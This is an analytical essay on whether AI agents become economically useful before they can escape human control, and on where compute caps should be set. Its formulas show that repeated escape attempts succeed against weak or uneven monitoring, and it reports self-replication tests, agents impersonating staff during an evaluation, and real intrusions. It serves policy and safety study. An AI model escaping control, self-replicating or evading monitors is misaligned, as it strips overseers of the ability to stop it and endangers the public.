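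If METR is right, Anthropic's July models lacked the competence to cause a catastrophe, even though models of that generation and earlier had broken into real systems. A brief intrusion takes much less competence than a severe and lasting loss of control. But a judgement based mainly on limited capability stops applying as capability grows. Within four months of the date METR's judgement covers, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which has a far higher automation rate than Fable 5.

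## Is the floor for economic usefulness the same as the floor for loss of control?

An agent reaches the economic floor when its work is worth more than it costs the person paying for it. If a good result is valuable and a bad one is easy to discard, an agent can reach this floor with a success rate far below 50%. Whether it could escape human control depends less on the payer's costs than on how many attempts it gets before somebody stops it.

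### When an agent is worth its cost

Suppose a client would normally pay a freelancer V dollars for a job but lets an agent try first. Running the agent costs c, and checking its result costs r (these letters have new meanings here). With probability p the result is acceptable and the client saves V. Otherwise the client hires the freelancer after all, and the failure also does damage averaging D, for example through a delay or a mistake that the check missed. The client's average gain is

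p × V − (1 − p) × D − c − r.

Using the agent pays when this is positive, which means

p > (c + r + D) / (V + D).

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) bases its model of AI at work on the same calculation, in which the user weighs the benefit of success against the loss from failure and the cost of the work. The delegation rule for time horizons, that p × t must exceed the time spent briefing and checking, is the special case where the agent costs nothing to run and its failures do no damage.

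Clients paid $600 on average for the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index, according to Brand and Burnham. The first row of the table uses a job of that value with invented costs, and each later row changes one item from the first.

| Situation | Success rate needed if failures do no damage | Success rate needed if each failure does $200 of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Job worth $600, agent costs $10, check costs $50 | 10% | 32.5% |
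| The agent becomes 13 times cheaper | 8.5% | 31.3% |
| Checking becomes half as expensive | 5.8% | 29.4% |
| The job is worth only $200 | 30% | 65% |
| Running the agent costs $150 | 33.3% | 50% |

Halving the cost of checking lowers the economic floor more than making the model 13 times cheaper, because checking was the larger cost. The value of the job matters more than either. A model can be above the floor for a $600 commission and below it for an equally difficult $200 one.

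Checking costs money but reduces the average damage from failure. Suppose an uncaught failure costs $800, and a $50 check catches three-quarters of failures before they do any harm. The average damage per failure is then $200, and the bar is 32.5%. If the client skips the check to save $50, the bar rises to 58% (810/1,400).

A failed attempt can also be worth something. If a rejected draft saves the client $60 of the freelancer's time, D is −$60 and the bar falls to zero, because that saving covers the cost of running and checking the agent.

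The calculation assumes that the freelancer always succeeds. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) instead compares an agent with a chatbot that also makes mistakes. The agent is worth using if its success rate exceeds the chatbot's by at least K/F, where K is the agent's extra cost in time and effort and F is the cost of a failure. If the chatbot succeeds 80% of the time and the agent costs $2 more per task, the agent needs to succeed 85% of the time when a failure costs $40, but only 80.5% when it costs $400. More expensive failures therefore raise the success rate the agent needs when the alternative is a dependable person, but lower it when the alternative is an error-prone tool.

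### How fast running costs fall

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used a METR chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. A human engineer cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

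If we ignore checking and damage, the success rate needed to break even is c/V. For GPT-5, that was 11% on the 45-minute tasks and 100% on the two-hour ones. No success rate could have justified o3's price at its full horizon. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially as horizons grew, so that real use would fall increasingly far behind METR's trend.

Ord also warned that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and might be several times too high. The method itself can also overstate costs, because a two-hour horizon partly reflects successes on longer tasks. Dividing the budget those tasks need by two hours makes a two-hour job look more expensive than it is.

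The price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly once a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest when the performance was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes a similar point in reply to Ord's related argument that training models by rewarding success mainly makes them more expensive to run.

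The two findings are compatible, since Ord looked at the longest tasks models could do and Roodman and Bye held performance fixed. If the cost of agents' work fell as fast as the cost of benchmark answers, a two-hour job that cost GPT-5 $240 would cost about $18 a year later, or 8% of the engineer's price. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market, and the ones they used did not include long jobs with tools. Still, the economic floor for a given job probably falls over time even if models become no more capable.

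Lower model prices help less with long jobs if reliability falls steeply with length. *Agent Economics* (Stakenborg, 2026) combines running costs with Ord's idea that agents have a half-life, so the chance of success halves with each fixed addition to a task's length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours and costs $15 per hour of human work it attempts, while an engineer costs $120 per hour and checking the agent's work is free. The agent succeeds at a 12-hour job one time in eight, so the client pays for eight attempts on average. At $180 each, these cost $1,440, the same as the engineer, and the engineer is cheaper for any longer job. Halving the agent's price raises this break-even length from 12 hours to 16, while doubling its half-life raises it to 24.

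METR's curve is less pessimistic. With a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the same agent breaks even on tasks of up to 28 hours, or 60 hours if its price is halved. METR has too few tasks of that length to show which curve is more accurate. Both calculations also assume that retrying a failed task gives the agent another chance to succeed, but GPT-5 failed a third of the two-hour tasks on every attempt.

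### Why checking is the harder cost to reduce

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents worked 88–97% faster than people and cost 90–96% less, but their work was of lower quality and sometimes contained fabricated content. People were 24.3% more efficient when they used AI for parts of their usual process, but 17.7% slower when they used it to automate the work, mainly because they had to verify and debug the results. Better models than these 2025 ones should produce work that needs less repair, but someone still has to establish this.

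OpenAI's paper *GDPval* (2025) estimates the savings when an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task themselves if the draft isn't good enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examines the times behind those estimates. An expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a draft, while GPT-5 produced one in about 4.5 minutes. With these times, and assuming failures do no damage, the expert breaks even if 28% of the drafts are good enough. An instant model would lower that only to 27%, because the expert would still have to review each draft.

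Judges rated GPT-5's drafts better than the expert's own work 39% of the time, which meets the threshold, but the gain was small. Work speeds up by a factor of 1.12 if the expert redoes every failed draft from scratch, and would speed up by a factor of 3.56 if repairs took no time. The actual speedup depends on how long repairs take, which nobody measured. Both estimates also assume that reviewers catch every mistake.

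*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms have a growing incentive to skip review, because computing power keeps making automation cheaper while checking depends on scarce experts and on results that may take a long time to appear. A firm that skips review saves time but accumulates hidden risks.

An employee's incentives can differ from the employer's. In the default settings of Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The table adds the assumption that doing the job by hand takes the worker 2 units of effort.

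| How the job gets done | Worker's average gain | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 2.5 | 6.9 |
| By the AI, unchecked | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| By the AI, with a worker who catches 59% of its errors | 4.1 | 8.6 |

A worker who can barely recognise the AI's errors does best by handing over the job without checking the result, but the firm loses. For the worker, using the unchecked AI is worthwhile if it succeeds more than 61% of the time, while the firm needs 73%. An AI that succeeds 65% of the time is therefore above the worker's floor for economic usefulness but below the firm's. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also show that a small difference in skill at checking can switch a worker from doing every job by hand to delegating every job.

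*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates what share of an agent's actions an owner should leave unreviewed when early errors cause later ones. In its example, if the expected harm from an action is about 30% of the cost of reviewing it, the owner should leave 78% of actions unreviewed. The share drops to 8% when the expected harm is 80% of the cost, and to zero once it exceeds the cost. An owner who counts only harm to the business will review too little if the agent can also harm other people.

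### An agent that can keep trying

An agent trying to copy itself to a computer that nobody monitors doesn't need a high success rate if it can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p and gets the agent stopped with chance q. Otherwise nothing changes and it makes another attempt. If P is the chance that it eventually succeeds, then

P = p + (1 − p − q) × P,

which gives

P = p / (p + q).

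For example, if p is 2% and q is 8%, the agent eventually succeeds 20% of the time. If q is instead 0.1%, an equally competent agent succeeds about 95% of the time. The agent has an even chance of success whenever p equals q, however small both are. It has a 5% chance when p is only a nineteenth of q, and even that would be alarming if success meant a lasting loss of control.

Real attempts are not independent, so repetition helps less than the formula implies. Suppose one target in five is badly protected, so that each attempt on it has a 10% chance of success, and the other four are beyond the agent's ability. The average chance is still 2%. With q at 0.1%, however, an agent that faces a single target chosen at random eventually succeeds only about 20% of the time, rather than the 95% the formula gives. An agent that can move from one target to the next regains much of the benefit of repetition,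 unless the defenders warn one another.

Uneven monitoring has the opposite effect. If half of all owners have a 16% chance of stopping the agent on each attempt and the other half have a 0.1% chance, the average is about 8%. If every owner had that average chance, an agent with p at 2% would succeed against 20% of them. With the uneven split, it succeeds against 53%, and most of those are the careless owners.

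The 2% in this example and the 10% for a freelance job are success rates on different tasks, so they don't show which floor is lower. METR's curve can put them roughly on one scale. If the curve's slope is 1, an agent needs a time horizon of t × p / (1 − p) to succeed at a rate p on a task that takes a person t hours. The freelance projects took 29 hours on average. The lengths of the dangerous tasks below are invented, and the threshold for them is a 50% chance of eventual success.

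| Task | Success rate needed per attempt | Horizon needed |
|---|---|---|
| Freelance job of 29 hours, harmless failures | 10% | 3.2 hours |
| Freelance job of 29 hours, $200 of damage per failure | 32.5% | 14 hours |
| Dangerous task of 100 hours, 2% chance of being stopped | 2% | 2 hours |
| Dangerous task of 100 hours, 20% chance of being stopped | 20% | 25 hours |
| Dangerous task of 1,000 hours, 2% chance of being stopped | 2% | 20 hours |

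The horizons are only illustrative, because agents' success on the freelance projects didn't follow the curve's decline with length, and nobody knows how long the dangerous tasks are. But plausible assumptions can put either floor lower, which helps explain why informed people disagree about the order.

### The case for a higher loss-of-control floor

A client wants the agent to succeed and supplies the files, passwords and software it needs. People trying to keep control would instead change passwords, disconnect machines and look for copies of the agent. Uuk and colleagues concentrate on power-seeking AI systems because a system that actively resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. An agent would have to act reliably for a long time against people trying to stop it, and a mistake that would delay a client's work by an afternoon could end its attempt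 to escape control.

The record so far fits this view. Firms were already paying for Anthropic's July 2026 models, which METR thought too limited to pose a high risk of catastrophe.

An agent that can save its progress has less need to act reliably for long stretches. If a plan has ten stages and each succeeds 70% of the time, an agent that must complete them in one unbroken run succeeds 2.8% of the time. If the agent can repeat failed stages, and each attempt carries a 0.1% chance of being stopped, it completes the plan 98.6% of the time. If the chance of being stopped is 8%, it completes the plan 34% of the time. These figures are too high because they assume independent attempts, but good monitoring still matters more in this example than the agent's reliability at each stage.

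The argument also covers only the routes to loss of control that people resist. It doesn't cover agents speeding up AI research, which developers want, or officials willingly handing over decisions bit by bit.

### The case for a lower one

In the break-even formula, the client bears the cost of every failure. The agent loses nothing by failing unless somebody stops it, and the formula for repeated attempts doesn't include V, c, r or D. A hobbyist, a government or a company that is losing money can also run an agent that would never pay for itself.

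Some agents have already made attempts of this kind and failed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on three events in October 2026, in which agents taking part in another organisation's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, but accessed no private data. Other agents have succeeded, including an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that failed nearly all the freelance projects. Incentives to skip checking also make agents less likely to be stopped.

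However, somebody has to pay for each attempt, and the chance of success depends on the number of attempts. With p at 2% and q at 0.1%, an agent that runs out of money after ten attempts succeeds only 18% of the time. An agent that covers its costs will run in far more places, and for longer, than one that people run at a loss. Crossing the economic floor can therefore make a model more dangerous even if its competence hasn't changed.

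Failures can also reduce an agent's chances of success because they alert defenders. If every attempt had an 80% chance of being detected, the rate monitors reached in METR's artificial scenarios, and detection always led to a shutdown, an agent with a 2% success rate would eventually succeed about 2.4% of the time. The case for a lower floor is therefore strong for brief incidents, such as the intrusions of 2026, but much weaker for lasting ones.

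### Can the floors be ranked at all?

Economic usefulness and loss of control can require different skills, though both cases assume that competence lies on one scale. An agent that designs kitchens needs good visual judgement and a sense of what clients like, while one that undermines its developer needs to know when it is being watched and how to avoid suspicion. Few clients would knowingly pay for strategic deception or self-preservation, two of the properties that Uuk and colleagues assess.

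If the skills are separate, one model could be dangerously good at sabotage but very bad at design, and another could be the reverse, so which floor is lower would depend on the model.

The general factor in benchmark scores is evidence against the two floors being completely separate. Programming, planning and recovering from mistakes are useful both for paid work and for getting around security, so training that improves them will tend to move a model towards both floors. Some of the properties Uuk and colleagues list, such as reward hacking (exploiting the way a task is scored), are more tendencies than skills, so they don't indicate how competent a model must be. Uuk and colleagues assess the properties one at a time and don't model how they combine, so their results can't establish that loss of control requires an unusual mixture of skills.

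The two floors can probably be ranked only for a particular job and a particular route to loss of control. If control is lost through a gradual handover of decisions, the floor for losing it is probably lower than the economic floor for most jobs. If the route requires an agent to keep copies of itself running against determined defenders, the floor is probably higher than for most freelance work. The two floors are nearly the same for AI research, which AI companies pay for, because an agent worth using to speed up AI development also contributes to development that may move faster than it can be checked.

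### What each criterion is good for

Each of the four criteria gives better information about one floor than about the other.

| Criterion | Floor it informs best | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Loss of control | METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, the skills needed to speed up AI research or break into systems |
| Success on open-ended work | Economic | The automation rate is the p in the break-even formula, measured on jobs with known prices |
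| Operation without supervision | Loss of control | A client can afford to help an agent now and then, but an agent evading its owner can't ask for help |
| Recovery from unfamiliar obstacles | Loss of control | A firm can keep its systems predictable, while defenders create new obstacles on purpose |

The time horizon is also a fair guide to the economic floor for programming, and progress per intervention also helps a firm estimate the cost of supervision. A buyer would still need to know r and D, which vary between workplaces. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over a task completely once the agent's work meets the full standard, because until then someone has to find and fix each mistake.

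None of the four criteria measures q, the chance that an attempt gets the agent stopped. This chance depends on how well the agent hides what it is doing and how closely people are watching, and a model could get much better at hiding without any change in its four scores. Estimating the loss-of-control floor therefore also requires testing whether agents can get past monitors, including ones as weak as those real owners use.

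## Which floor should a compute cap target, and could a cap hit it?

A compute cap limits how much computation goes into a model, so whoever sets it has to decide what level of competence that amount corresponds to. Two detailed proposals for a ban set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand, mainly because the caps are meant to serve different purposes.

### A cap against superintelligence

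In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the speed at which any AI system runs. The total includes the training of every model that contributed to the output, so a scaffold could not combine three different models trained with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP each. Governments could adjust both limits.

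Aguirre mainly wants to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was higher than the compute used in any training run known at the time. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4's, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, so the cap would probably start to limit training runs almost at once. Anthropic's Mythos may already have reached it, since a rough estimate on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of *My picture of the present in AI*, puts its training compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP.

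Aguirre calls compute limits a "somewhat blunt tool", because compute only approximates capability and capability only approximates risk. Unless the cap is quite low, it probably won't stop AI that could seriously disrupt society. Aguirre therefore adds rules for systems below the cap, based on their autonomy, generality and intelligence.

The essay's *Appendixes* define all three. A system has strong autonomy if it is "able to perform, or can easily be made to perform, many-step tasks" or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and trading bots have it, but GPT-4 does not. GPT-4 does have strong generality, which means a wide range of uses, including tasks the developer didn't train the system for. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best, as OpenAI's o3 does.

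| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, with a permanent off switch |
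| 4 | Above either compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Setting up regulators to judge such cases takes years, so Aguirre would change liability law first. Developers and operators of a system strong in all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system qualifies for a "safe harbour", for example because it is passive, meaning that it has very little ability to act or carry out complex tasks without direct human control, "even under modest modification".

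### A cap against anything dangerous

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much lower limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Under their draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could monitor them. Further training of models that already existed when the treaty took effect would be limited to 10²³ FLOP.

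The treaty would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so hobbyists are unlikely to pass the monitoring threshold by accident. Even at full speed, a hidden cluster of that size would need two years to reach 10²⁴.

Scher and colleagues concede that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels". They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They chose 10²⁴ because they expected models below it to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and it left some room for algorithms to improve. Several strong open-weight models of that year used more compute, including DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10²⁴) and gpt-oss-120B (5 × 10²⁴).

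The two caps conflict less than they appear to, because they have different targets. Aguirre's cap only has to stop superintelligence, since liability and the tiers deal with less capable dangerous systems. MIRI's treaty puts few restrictions on how people use a finished model, so its cap has to stop every dangerous general-purpose model.

### Thresholds that prohibit nothing

Existing laws also use training compute, but only to decide which developers have extra duties. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the threshold as 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ FLOP in California and New York.

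| Rule | Training compute, in FLOP | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²² | Advance approval and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| European Union law | 10²⁵ | Extra duties for the developer |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁵ | Reporting to a regulator |
| California and New York law | 10²⁶ | Extra duties for the developer |
| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Ban |

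In California, any developer above the threshold must publish a transparency report. One with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill sets no particular standards for these documents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage the risks. That may change, since the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November 2026 (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

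A fixed threshold covers more developers every year. Epoch AI's *Model counts* identifies Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. California must therefore review its definitions every year, according to the National Law Review.

Even a threshold that only imposes duties has critics. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed federal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than small developers. But if such a threshold is ten times too low, it creates some unnecessary paperwork, and a legislature can fix it the following year. A ban set ten times too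 low would keep useful models from being built, and one set ten times too high may permit the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

### Aiming at the loss-of-control floor

Governments could set a cap just below the loss-of-control floor, so that people keep every useful agent that isn't dangerous in this way. If the cap is too low, developers lose sales and their customers lose agents that would have been safe, but governments can correct the mistake by raising the cap. If the cap is too high, the harm falls on everyone, including people who never used AI or had any say in the decision, and the mistake may be impossible to correct.

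A simple calculation shows how much this asymmetry matters. Suppose that raising the cap tenfold brings society a benefit B, and that it adds a probability d that the cap is above the floor, in which case society suffers a harm H. Raising the cap is worthwhile only if

B > d × H, or equivalently d < B / H.

If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, d must be below 0.1%. The evidence about the floor is far too weak to show that d is that small, so anyone who accepts that ratio should want a low cap. Someone who thinks the harm is only five times the benefit can accept a d of up to 20%. Much of the disagreement about caps is therefore about how bad and how permanent a loss of control would be, which better tests of agents wouldn't settle.

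What a compute cap can achieve depends on how control is lost. No practical cap could prevent officials from gradually handing decisions to a simple model. A cap low enough to stop agents from speeding up AI research would also ban the agents that AI companies most want to use. A cap has the best chance of blocking dangerous agents while allowing useful ones if control is lost to agents that spread and survive despite determined defenders.

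### Aiming at the lower of the two floors

A more cautious legislature could set the cap below both floors, so that no agent worth paying for exists either. This comes closest to the tool-only regime that some advocates want. One argument for it is that economic usefulness is much easier to observe than the ability to escape human control, because firms leave a public record when they buy an agent's work. Removing the market would also reduce the number of agents running, and so the number of attempts to evade control.

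However, the gap between the floors is a poor margin of safety, because it doesn't depend on how uncertain the loss-of-control floor is. Suppose the best estimate of that floor is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the true value could be ten times lower or higher. A cap set at an economic floor of 5 × 10²⁴ would be half the best estimate, but it would have to be a tenth to cover the uncertainty. A cap set at an economic floor of 10²² would be a thousand times below the best estimate and would sacrifice far more than caution requires. If the loss-of-control floor is the lower of the two, setting the cap at the lower floor adds no margin.

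The economic floor also differs from job to job. To stop every agent that someone would pay for, the cap would have to be below the floor for the cheapest and easiest job, which would also block many ordinary chatbots. If this caution is unnecessary, most of the harm falls on the people who would have used those agents. Even with such a cap, the public is harmed if the loss-of-control floor is lower than anyone estimated.

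### Regulating autonomy instead

Aguirre's tiers suggest a third approach, in which the law regulates autonomy directly and sets no competence floor. This fits the finding that autonomy is largely a design decision. A hospital could use a very capable model to answer doctors' questions, and the model's developer would face stricter rules only for a version that acts by itself.

It is hard to decide which systems are autonomous. Aguirre's definition of strong autonomy addresses human help and, with the words "can easily be made to perform", scaffolds. But it gives no success rate, and "many-step" could mean five steps or five thousand. With the Mingbird scaffold, even a two-billion-parameter model did well on many-step jobs, so it arguably has strong autonomy. Yet Aguirre gives the much larger GPT-4 as an example of a system without it. If a free scaffold is enough to make a model autonomous,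 very few general-purpose models are passive.

Aguirre's safe harbour also protects some systems that could contribute to a loss of control. A model that only recommends whether to approve planning applications is clearly passive, but a city can come to depend on it so heavily that nobody can overrule it.

This approach relies on liability to make developers pay for their mistakes. That works for ordinary accidents, but no company could compensate the public for a lasting loss of control, and there might be no court left to order compensation. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale risks and wants to use licensing instead. Licensing works best for a few large companies and is much harder to apply to thousands of people who download a model and write their own scaffold. If the definition is too broad, small developers will pay for audits of harmless agents,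 and if it is too narrow, the public will be exposed to risks from the agents it leaves out.

The loss-of-control floor is the best target for a compute cap, since losing control is the harm that justifies a ban. The cap should sit below that floor, by a margin that depends on how uncertain the floor's location is. Rules about autonomy are better suited to the weaker agents that any tolerable cap would allow. This combination of a cap and autonomy rules resembles Aguirre's, but it doesn't establish whether 10²⁷ is the right number.

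### A limit that seems to fit

To set a compute cap at a competence floor, a regulator has to estimate how much training compute that level of competence takes. Shanghai AI Lab's replication test is a rare opportunity to try this, because it tested three sizes of Qwen2.5 whose training compute can be estimated.

Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. This gives the standard approximation

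training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

Alibaba's Qwen Team reports a pre-training dataset of 18 trillion tokens in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The table is based on the three models' nominal sizes and the assumption that each trained on the whole dataset.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Compared with MIRI's limit | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.76 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 24% below | 0% |
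| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.5 times as much | 40% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7.8 times as much | 100% |

Later training on example answers hardly changes these estimates. The Qwen Team used about a million examples, twice each. Even if every example had reached the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, that would add 66 billion tokens, or 0.4%.

MIRI's limit falls exactly where a regulator would want it, between the model that never copied itself and the two that did. Aguirre's cap is nearly 130 times the compute of the largest of the three, so it would allow them all. But the neat result for MIRI's limit disappears when other models are included. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives these results for the same test:

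| Model | Parameters | Replicated | GAIA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 8 billion | 80% | 13.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24 billion | 70% | 8.5% |
| QwQ | 32 billion | 100% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 70% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 80% | 12.1% |

Llama 3.3 never replicated, but the older Llama 3.1 of the same size did so in 70% of trials despite a lower score on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. The small Qwen3 replicated twice as often as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Even if Alibaba trained the small Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, its training would have used only half as much compute. A cap set between those two amounts of compute would ban the model that replicated less often.

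Luck may also play a part, since a model that replicates a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of never doing so in ten trials.

The test doesn't isolate competence either, since the instructions never mentioned copying. Before making a copy, an agent had to look for spare resources and decide to use them. The smallest Qwen2.5 completed that stage in three of its ten trials, so it usually failed before it tried to copy itself. Llama 3.3 completed the stage every time but never made a copy. Either model might do better if someone told it to replicate, as a malicious user would.

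Finally, all these numbers come from one situation, an overloaded service on a cluster that the agent had permission to manage. A February 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* added a harsher situation, in which an automatic process regularly shuts down services to free up resources. The compute needed to replicate there, or against defenders, could be quite different. The test supports only the much weaker conclusion that a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have excluded some models that can copy themselves when nobody stops them.

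### Better algorithms

Even a perfectly placed cap would soon be in the wrong place, because developers keep finding ways to get more competence from the same compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If a floor takes C₀ FLOP to reach today, then after t years it takes

C(t) = C₀ / 3^t.

At this rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would match one that takes 27 times as much today. Developers could match the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 within MIRI's limit about 1.9 years after its release, in the second half of 2026. To hold the permitted level of competence constant, the treaty would have to lower its ban threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. By then, 16 chips could exceed the new threshold in a week.

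Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. Another advance of that size would use up most of a tenfold safety margin, perhaps before regulators noticed. AI is doing a growing share of AI research, so the average rate may now be higher than threefold.

Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research as well as training. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, the restrictions would cover methods that greatly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. The coalition would test new models and lower the thresholds when necessary. The head of its technical body could lower them immediately for up to thirty days.

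The research ban may matter more than the initial number. If it slowed progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the compute needed to reach a given level would fall a hundredfold in 25 years instead of four. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which would make the ban easier to verify. But a mathematician's notes are much easier to hide than a data centre, so the ban would still be harder to enforce than limits on chips.

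Aguirre relies mainly on lowering the cap. In one study the essay cites, the compute needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Aguirre warns that a cap wouldn't remain useful for long if the same trend applied to the most capable AI systems. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁷ would have to fall to about 10²⁵ in five years to hold competence constant.

### Small models that learn from large ones

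A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. The small model acquires some of the large one's competence for a fraction of the compute. Whether this gets around a cap depends on what the cap counts.

Aguirre would count the large model's training as part of the small one's. The Qwen Team used Qwen2, an earlier model with 72 billion parameters, to write some of the training data for Qwen2.5. Alibaba had trained Qwen2 on 7 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same formula. Aguirre's method therefore raises the total for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, the only one of the three that was below 10²⁴, from 0.76 × 10²⁴ to at least 3.8 × 10²⁴.

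Aguirre's method is harder to check because an inspector has to know where the training data came from, and web pages increasingly contain model-written text. The count also stops wherever a person has significantly changed the data, so developers could argue about how much editing counts as significant.

MIRI's draft counts only operations that adjust a model's own parameters, so the count for a distilled model leaves out the training of the large model it learned from. The technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques, but that list doesn't apply to training runs below 10²² FLOP. California's law also counts fine-tuning and other later changes to the model, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). This stops a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting one model's training into stages, which is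 a separate problem from distillation.

### Further training of existing models

QwQ's developers made it by giving the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 more training in reasoning, without changing the number of parameters. QwQ copied itself in every trial, while Qwen2.5 did so in 40% of its trials. Further training can therefore change what an agent does without a new pre-training run.

MIRI intends its limit of 10²³ FLOP on such training to prevent large changes to existing models. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the limit allows about 520 billion tokens, nearly eight times the most that the Qwen Team could have used for training on example answers. The limit might well have allowed QwQ. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, also uses compute to generate the attempts. MIRI's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, but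 the coalition would still have to decide how to count the attempts.

### Scaffolds and running time

A scaffold doesn't change a model's parameters. The two-billion-parameter model that improved so much under Mingbird would have needed to train on 83 trillion tokens to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times as many as Qwen2.5 was trained on. It is therefore very likely below MIRI's limit, yet it works as an agent if the bar is an average score of 0.75 on Wang and Huang's tasks. By that standard, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP cannot enforce a rule that AI systems must remain tools.

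MIRI's draft doesn't control prompting or other methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, so people could go on improving scaffolds. Aguirre's definitions do cover scaffolds, since a system isn't passive if a modest modification lets it act by itself. A regulator would still have to guess which scaffolds people will write after the model's release.

Extra inference compute can also raise an agent's success rate, as it did in UK AISI's cybersecurity tests. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is meant to stop developers from replacing training with ever more inference. It might slow a superintelligence, but it is too high to have any effect on an ordinary agent that keeps trying until something works. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 72-billion-parameter model producing 50 tokens a second uses about 7 × 10¹² FLOP per second. A single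 system could run about 14 million copies at once before reaching the limit.

MIRI's draft doesn't limit inference, because Scher and colleagues want people to keep using existing AI and consider controls on inference more invasive. In theory, the 16 chips anyone could own without monitoring are fast enough to run about 2,200 copies of that 72-billion-parameter model, though real systems are less efficient.

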